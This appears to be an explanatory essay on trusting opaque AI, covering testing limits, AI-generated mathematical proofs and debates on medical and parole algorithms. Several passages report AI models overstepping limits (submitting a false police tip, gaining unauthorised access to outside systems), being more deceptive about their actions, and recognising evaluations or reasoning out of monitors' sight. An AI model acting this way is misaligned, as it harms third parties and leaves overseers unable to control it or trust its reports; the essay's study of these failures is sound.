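In Anthropic's experiment on approving commands, testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. If reviewers who caught errors at that rate found none in 3,000 cases, they could claim only that the error rate was below about 1 in 136. The bank also can't detect some of its errors, because it learns when a borrower fails to repay but not whether someone it refused would have repaid.

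Anthropic had trouble finding failures in its own tests. On 9 October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where its Claude models exploited a flaw in server software, worked around restrictions to reach data, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of these websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

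In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip saying it might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

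The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic did not find it in its test logs until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police in October. For more than two months, anyone counting the model's known failures would have missed this one. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

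Over the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out some transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, in the omitted transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this review found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

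That search is far more thorough than most users of AI could make, and finding the known incidents again is a useful check. But four incidents are too few to show how many the search would miss, especially incidents of a kind nobody thought to look for.

All four incidents happened in tests where Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The testers were wrong about the test conditions as well as about what the model would do.

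A failure rate also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. But AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic had disabled the misuse safeguards that its generally available models have. The figure is good evidence about that test, but it is no reason to expect a fifth of ordinary conversations to go the same way. A million harmless conversations would likewise have been poor evidence about what the model would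 do in the test.

### A new version and a failed test

When a developer changes a model, the old record may no longer apply. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked it to do, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and one on reporting what it had done. Anyone who had relied on the earlier model's record would have expected the new version to be at least as safe.

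OpenAI found this by giving the model tasks and looking at what it did, without needing a full account of its inner workings. Hinton had proposed in 2018 that regulators should judge AI this way. The decision meant giving up a product launch, so OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the fault.

Tests like these are good at finding common faults. If a model misbehaves in one case out of 20, 60 independent trials have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. If it misbehaves in one case in a million, 60 trials will almost certainly miss it. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, since a pass may mean only that the test was too short or didn't include the situation that triggers the fault. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that testing can stop an unsafe release, but not how many faults OpenAI's tests have missed.

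### Systems that can recognise a test

All of these methods rely on the system behaving in use as it did in tests. Volkswagen exploited that assumption for years. It sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test and clean the exhaust more thoroughly during it. On the road, some of the cars released up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would only have added to their good record. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference because they put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

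Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This may not change the model's behaviour, just as a driver already keeping to the limit may notice a speed camera without slowing down. But if it does, the developer may be measuring only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

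According to AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Good results from such an evaluation are therefore harder to interpret, though the 96 per cent figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour that often.

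Testers have partly made up for this by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model behaved well only because it had spotted a test, its reasoning might reveal that. But models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

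A model that can do more thinking out of sight can also decide more things out of sight, which matters for testing even though doing mathematics silently is not a sign of deception. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) define a model as monitorable to the extent that people can catch it doing something undesirable. They report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

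Developers could avoid the problem of recognition by judging models on records of real use, much as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. But the failures in those records would already have affected real people, and somebody would still have to notice them.

### What partial understanding adds

Knowing a little about how a system works can make the same test results much more informative. Few people propose choosing between testing a system and understanding it completely.

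It can show testers where to look. If the bank learns that its network depends heavily on how regular an applicant's income is, it can test more people with irregular incomes. The sample then contains too many of these people, so the bank must weight each group's results by the group's real share of applicants to estimate the overall error rate. Zhao recommends this kind of correction for anyone who uses fault-finding tests as evidence of reliability.

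Partial understanding of a system can also help rule out explanations for a good record other than reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program may pass every test because the tests happened to be easy for it, and that an assessor needs additional evidence to exclude this. A few failures can sometimes increase confidence in the program, because they show that the tests were hard enough to reveal faults.

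An invented example shows how much the additional evidence can matter. Before testing, the bank thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its network almost never errs and a 30 per cent chance that it errs once in 100 cases, both in tests and in use. The remaining 10 per cent is the chance that the network errs once in 100 cases in use but never in tests, either because it recognises the tests or because, as with the asthma patients, the fault doesn't show in old records. The bank runs 3,000 tests and finds no errors. Specialists then inspect the network with a method that finds such a hidden fault 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and they find nothing.

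| Possibility | Before testing | After 3,000 clean tests | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never errs | 60% | 86% | 97% |
| Errs in tests and in use | 30% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Errs only in use | 10% | 14% | 3% |

The tests almost rule out an ordinary bad network. They slightly raise the probability of a hidden fault, because a network with one is one of only two possibilities left. Another three million clean tests would leave that probability at 14 per cent. The inspection cuts it to 3 per cent, even though the specialists may still know very little about how the network makes most of its decisions.

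The result depends heavily on how good the inspection is. If it found only a fifth of hidden faults, the 14 per cent would fall only to 12 per cent. Researchers can estimate this by planting faults in models and counting how many the inspectors find, as Anthropic has done. But those results are also a track record, with the same limits as any other, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

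Aircraft makers also combine the two kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, but that a new type of aircraft might make only about 1,000 test flights before regulators certify it. On their own, 1,000 clean flights give only an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean. Much of the remaining confidence comes from engineers examining the software and how it was made. At the start, regulators need only enough evidence for a small fleet over perhaps six months, not for the aircraft's whole life. If those flights go well, they help to justify a larger fleet for the next six months.

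AI companies can copy the gradual release more easily than the examination. Nobody could argue that a large language model probably has no serious faults, as aircraft engineers can about a program. AI companies can make narrower arguments, for instance that ordinary software around the bank's network will block any loan above a certain size. A programmer can check that by reading a few lines of code. On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it wrote that training the most advanced models should eventually require a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks. It acknowledged that making such arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

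A gradual release also requires the system to stay the same long enough to build a track record. A developer who replaces a chatbot's model every few months would have to show each time how much of the old evidence still applies.

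## What do science and mathematics lose when answers come without understanding?

A good track record can justify trusting an AI system's next answer even if nobody knows why the answer is true. That may be enough for a bank, but scientists and mathematicians usually also want the reason, because it helps them see where a result stops applying and how to solve the next problem. The loss is clearest in mathematics, where a computer can now confirm a proof that no person has followed. In biology, the best-known case of answers without understanding is AlphaFold.

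### Protein shapes and protein folding

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only after folding into the right shape. Biologists have long wanted both to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids and to explain how the chain reaches it. A chain of 100 amino acids, each with only three possible positions, could take 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal concluded in the 1960s that a chain can't reach its folded shape through a random search.

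AlphaFold 2 solved much of the problem of predicting a protein's folded shape. It learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold can use that clue without modelling how the chain folds.

Beisbart suggests one could perhaps say that AlphaFold 2 provides an understanding of folding. Four structural biologists, led by Peter Moore, had disagreed in a 2022 letter to *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". That year, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues at Oxford compared real folding routes with those implied by AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs. The programs predicted the routes worse than a simple rule based on features such as chain length.

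James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold had learned some of the physics. They gave it candidate shapes without any information about related proteins, and it was good at telling accurate shapes from inaccurate ones. Both findings can be right, because a program may recognise a stable final shape without representing how the chain gets there.

AlphaFold's predictions are excellent on average but poor for proteins that switch between two shapes, and a biologist who knew only the average would not expect this. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of predictions for such proteins. AlphaFold predicted both shapes for 35 per cent of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not.

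Even so, biologists have gained far more from AlphaFold than they have lost. They can use a predicted shape to see where a drug might attach or to explain how a mutation does damage, even without an explanation of why the protein folds that way.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians used to get the answer and the explanation together. A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to a conclusion, and hardly anyone could construct a long one without understanding the ideas behind it. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede say they think a real solution needs both a "logical" proof, which a machine can check step by step, and an "intelligible" one, which conveys ideas that people can use elsewhere.

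Mathematicians got an answer without understanding in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of about 1,500 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer then confirmed that a smaller map would also need five colours, which is impossible if the first map was the smallest. No person could check all those cases by hand.

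Other mathematicians later simplified the proof, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a computer check every step. Going through the cases shows only that no map needs more than four colours. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (Srivastava, 2026) points out that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four are enough.

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston argued that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was right. Mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true. He compared them to people who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise they didn't want the list. In his view, mathematicians produce human understanding.

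People now often quote Thurston's essay in arguments against AI, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that they tend to forget what prompted it. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised Thurston for announcing a major theorem with too little published proof, so he was defending his own way of working. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn cautioned him about extrapolating from his own extraordinary abilities to what other mathematicians need.

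People can feel that they understand an argument that doesn't work. Thurston's example of a sound proof was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had quickly come to believe because of its main ideas. Within months it turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so fast that colleagues told him he was "killing the field". Students stopped entering it, though many interesting questions remained. He blamed papers that were hard to learn from and a system that left others little to earn credit for. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent out informal notes explaining how he thought. His mailing list grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the notes.

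### What Lean checks

Lean is a program for writing mathematics as code, and its core checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result they use.

Nobody has to understand an AI system, trust it or rely on its track record to accept a Lean proof it wrote, because the check works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

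People still have to check that the code proves what they think it proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. His code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof too.

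An expert can spot the error in two lines of code, but one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. Lean can also have bugs, including one that programmers found in its core in 2026, so careful users run several independent checkers.

Even a perfect check of a proof may not show a reader why the theorem is true. People sometimes learn why when they write the Lean code themselves. In 2020 the German mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem of his that he didn't entirely trust. Half a year later, after working with the team translating it into Lean, he said he had finally learned what made the proof work. If an AI system writes the code, nobody has to go through that process, and people may learn less about the proof, just as programmers learn less about software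 that AI writes for them.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, by proving that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The proof came as a written paper and as Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that there seems little doubt the solution is correct, even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible".

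The Lean proof also does not correspond to the written proof, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* shows (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a valid proof of it. But a student who spends months on the written proof may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it.

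About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena adds that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but its code proves only a corollary.

The most extreme case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, gives the best possible bound on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

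A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard library. Dozens of people ran the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

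On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had told Vakil of problems in the draft, which AI models had helped them find. The proof that mathematicians could follow therefore seemed to contain mistakes, and nobody could follow Alpöge's, although it was certainly correct.

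### What an answer is worth on its own

For some purposes, it is enough to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee the result only if a more general form of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge proved that form too. Mathematicians can now treat Miller's guarantee, and many other theorems that assumed the hypothesis, as unconditional without reading the code.

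A few days before OpenAI's announcement, the Fields Medalist Terence Tao (2026) explained that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, would hardly change how anyone models the weather, because engineers already know how well their methods work. Mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the ideas they expected to find while solving it. Tao feared that an AI solution could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances."

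An AI result on the 3SUM problem shows how small the direct benefit of an answer can be. The problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published one that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. On a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the work, if steps in both methods take equally long. Nearly all the value is in learning that the assumption was wrong, and in whatever idea made the faster method possible.

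An internal Anthropic model had found the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. On 26 October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. In this case too, people posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

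In both cases experts had a checked result and still wanted a better explanation of it. Avigad and colleagues also single out two earlier results, one by OpenAI on distances between points and one by Anthropic on the Riemann zeta function. Both added to understanding, and other mathematicians built on them. So AI proofs don't have to be obscure, and some of the obscurity comes from how companies choose to publish them.

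Srivastava holds that each person has to rebuild an understanding of a proof for themselves, and that no machine can give it to them. This is true, but it is also true of textbooks, and people learn a great deal from those. An AI system that explained its proofs well could leave mathematicians understanding more than they do now.

### Whether people can keep up

Avigad and colleagues call most of OpenAI's October manuscripts "impenetrable". Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say what they did, which steps were new and which were already known. A journal would send such papers back to a human author for rewriting. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", which leaves other people to do the rest of the work.

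The amount of work depends mainly on how well the papers are written. Thurston thought specialists could understand a normal paper of 15 to 20 pages in a few hours or perhaps days. At two days each, 722 such papers would take one person about six years, but a hundred specialists sharing them could finish in three weeks. A much larger release, or one that nobody can follow without reconstructing the ideas, could take up a good part of the profession's time. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can already produce a decent result within an hour.

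Nobody will read the 250,000-page Riemann proof from beginning to end, which would take 50 working years at 20 pages a day. Mathematicians instead want to extract its strategy. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres quotes, expects that to take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. A proof about a simpler model of fluids, which had been written up for people to read, ranked first.

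Tao noted that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about the Riemann proof. After an earlier result by two of the same authors, Tao (2026) found it refreshing when one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, explained the main ideas over the phone. Thurston observed that one specialist can often tell another in minutes what would take hours to get from a paper. The specialist explaining the idea has to understand it first.

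AI can help with the reading too, though not always reliably. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code's 175,187 files, uses a classifier to predict each file's field of mathematics. The predictions match a language model's reading only about half the time.

Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians should stop competing with machines to produce theorems. They want universities to hire and train people for judgement, explanation and a deep grasp of the subject, and to assess these more through talks, discussion and oral exams than by counting papers. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds the mood among mathematicians who blog "generally positive and encouraging".

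Younger mathematicians seem less cheerful. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all answered before OpenAI's October release. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 per cent expected academic posts to become harder to get.

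Many of them use AI reluctantly. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of those who used it for research disliked doing so. About 17 per cent of all respondents still paid $200 a month for the most powerful version of ChatGPT. The article attributes this largely to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

The survey probably overstates the pessimism. It began as a questionnaire within one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) quotes the main question, which asked only whether the probability of staying had changed. Someone who went from 95 to 90 per cent sure of staying therefore counts the same as someone who has decided to leave.

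If even a small part of the 70 per cent do leave, mathematics will have fewer people to explain its growing stock of results. That would repeat what happened in the study of foliations, which young people left while there was still plenty to understand. The intellectual debt that Zittrain described would then grow faster, because results would keep accumulating while fewer people worked to explain them.

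### Illusions of understanding

Unlike mathematicians, who at least know that they don't understand the Riemann proof, scientists may not always notice what they are missing. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead to a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less."

Messeri and Crockett reviewed proposals to have AI search the literature, suggest hypotheses, stand in for human volunteers, analyse data and judge papers. They argued that such tools could mislead scientists into thinking they understand something because a model predicts it well. Scientists might also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test, or treat a model as neutral though it reflects the people who built it and the data used to train it.

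In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. They had apparently mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of how it works. A biologist who has used AlphaFold for years could make the same mistake about protein folding.

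In 2025, Eric Schulz and colleagues replied to such concerns that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with human colleagues. Scientists already depend on statisticians and technicians whose work they can't fully follow. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks each scientist should understand everything. But a statistician understands the analysis and can usually explain it to the team, whereas an opaque model may reach its answer in a way that no one understands.

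Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues found evidence supporting the worry about overconfidence. They had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve logic problems from a law school entrance exam. The participants scored about 3 points higher than an earlier group who had worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. The participants were not scientists, though, and misjudging a score is different from misjudging how well one understands a subject.

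Messeri and Crockett also expected AI to narrow research, because scientists would favour questions that suit the tools. They compared the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. In January 2026 Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues tested this on 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a whole, research that used AI covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

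This supports the prediction, but the narrowing is modest. The study was also observational, and AI may have attracted people already working in crowded fields with plenty of data. Most of the papers predate chatbots, which suit a wider range of questions than older methods.

In mathematics, AI could even spread attention over more problems. No human team would have tried 4,000 problems across geometry, algebra and computer science at once, and probably nobody had worked on some of them for years. But people had posed those problems, often because they understood earlier results well enough to see what was missing.

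## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI system that nobody understands?

It can be reasonable to rely on an AI system that nobody understands if people get better results with it than without it and somebody can still catch its mistakes and justify the decisions it influences. Some philosophers have approached this answer by asking why a patient should care how a program reached a correct diagnosis, and others by asking why a prisoner should accept a refusal of parole that nobody can explain.

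### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known defence of opaque AI in medicine comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that nobody can explain if careful tests show that it works.
2. Hospitals can test an AI system as carefully as a treatment.
3. Doctors are therefore right to use an AI system that nobody can explain if careful tests show that it works.

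*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts London's examples of aspirin and lithium. Doctors have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for half a century without being sure why it works. A convincing explanation can also do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that patients did as well after smaller operations.

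The weak point in London's argument is what counts as a careful test. A drug trial records which patients recover, but developers of medical AI often measure only how many scans a system labels correctly, which leaves out what doctors do with the labels. London recognised this and wanted hospitals to compare AI systems with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health. He also wanted them to use each system only for tasks on which it had passed. With those conditions his argument is sound, but it shows only that doctors may use an opaque system. Hatherley and colleagues point out that doctors could still have good reason to prefer one they understand.

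### The cost of refusing a more accurate system

London also made a stronger claim. Unless a simpler model brings patients some other benefit, he wrote, a blanket preference for it is "simply a lethal prejudice". The reasoning is:

1. For some medical tasks, the most accurate system is opaque.
2. A less accurate system makes more mistakes, and some of those mistakes kill patients.
3. Understanding the system brings patients no benefit large enough to make up for those deaths.
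4. Hospitals should therefore choose the more accurate system, even if nobody understands it.

Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital scans this year have cancer. An opaque system flags 920 of them and a readable one flags 880. Choosing the readable system seems to deprive 40 patients of an early diagnosis. This assumes that no readable system could match the opaque one and that doctors would respond equally well to either, and critics dispute both assumptions.

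### Simple models that predict as well

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a model they can read. Her argument is about data that fit in a table with meaningful columns, such as age, blood pressure or number of past convictions:

1. With such data, simple models usually predict about as well as opaque ones.
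2. People can find the faults in a simple model more easily.
3. When two models are equally accurate and the stakes are high, people should use the one whose faults they can find.
4. For high-stakes decisions that rest on such data, they should therefore normally use a simple model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, mostly about age and past offences, predicts arrests equally well. One of the rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did just as well.

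A readable model can also become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the best and worst methods differed by at most 1 per cent. The team made much larger gains by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

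Rudin doesn't think developers can solve the problem by adding a second model to explain an opaque one. If the explanation always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also predict every score correctly and still give the wrong reason. In American data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so someone could reproduce many COMPAS scores from a formula that includes race, even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

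The best reply to Rudin is that simple models are sometimes less accurate. Breiman's random forest clearly beat a standard formula at predicting which hepatitis patients would die, even though those data came in a table. Scans and ordinary text don't come in tables, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can draft a contract. Rudin's claim is therefore a good reason to try a simple model first, but a hospital can't know from it in advance whether the simple model will be as accurate as a complex one.

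Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, take a similar view of a wider range of uses, including medical images. They argue that people face a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if they can't have both and neither option is clearly better for the purpose. Once people specify what a model is for and where they will use it, one option often turns out to be better, or a single model offers both. For example, if the bank's loan network predicts repayment hardly better than the three-term formula, the bank has no reason to use a network with 30,100 weights.

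### Accuracy that has to pass through people

Hatherley and colleagues question the link between accurate output and healthy patients. They argue as follows:

1. A medical AI system helps patients only if doctors respond well to what it tells them.
2. Doctors may respond worse to a system they can't interpret.
3. A less accurate system that doctors can interpret may therefore help patients more.

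In the cancer example, suppose that doctors act on 85 per cent of the opaque system's correct alerts and 95 per cent of the readable system's, and miss the cancers flagged by the rest. They would then find 782 cancers with the opaque system and 836 with the readable one, a difference of 54 in favour of the less accurate system.

People sometimes ignore good advice. Hatherley and colleagues cite research showing that users are most likely to reject a program's advice if they are experts, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their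 own answer.

Other people follow a good system too closely. In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Buijsman also describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and made worse decisions than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate.

These studies show that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee good decisions. They don't show that a readable system would have led to better ones. The 95 per cent in the cancer example is also invented. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation, such as a score for how much each input mattered, have hardly changed how people rely on AI. He blames poor explanations, because people who saw them could not predict the system's behaviour any better. In Nicolas Spatola's experiment with reasoning puzzles, people who saw a chatbot's explanations relied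 on it less than people who saw only its answers. The people who had relied on it most did worst once it began to make more mistakes.

A hospital can settle the matter only by comparing patients' health under both arrangements, the kind of trial London asked for. Hatherley and colleagues agree with him that opaque systems could greatly benefit medicine. They add that if doctors refuse to use such systems, even if only out of prejudice, developers have a reason to build readable ones. That practical reason would disappear if doctors changed their minds.

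### Human judgement is opaque too

A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but they may not be the real ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. A checker influenced in this way would probably mention income instead, and believe it. Their critic Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their case roughly like this:

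1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
2. If they are, nobody should demand more transparency from them.
3. The demand that opaque AI should be more transparent is therefore mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but think people often ask for the wrong kind. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, her friends explain that she wants to save money for a house. A list of what her nerve cells were doing would be longer and less useful. Zerilli and colleagues think an AI system's decisions should be explained at the same level, by the considerations that counted for and against them, and that the system's inner workings are usually irrelevant.

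Hill replies that human opacity is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way, so people have long experience of how others go wrong. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and can fail in ways that no person would. They may also give plausible reasons that hide how unlike human minds they are. Hill's most dramatic example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips, but he applies the point to discrimination too. People know how a prejudiced official tends to behave, but a model might discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for.

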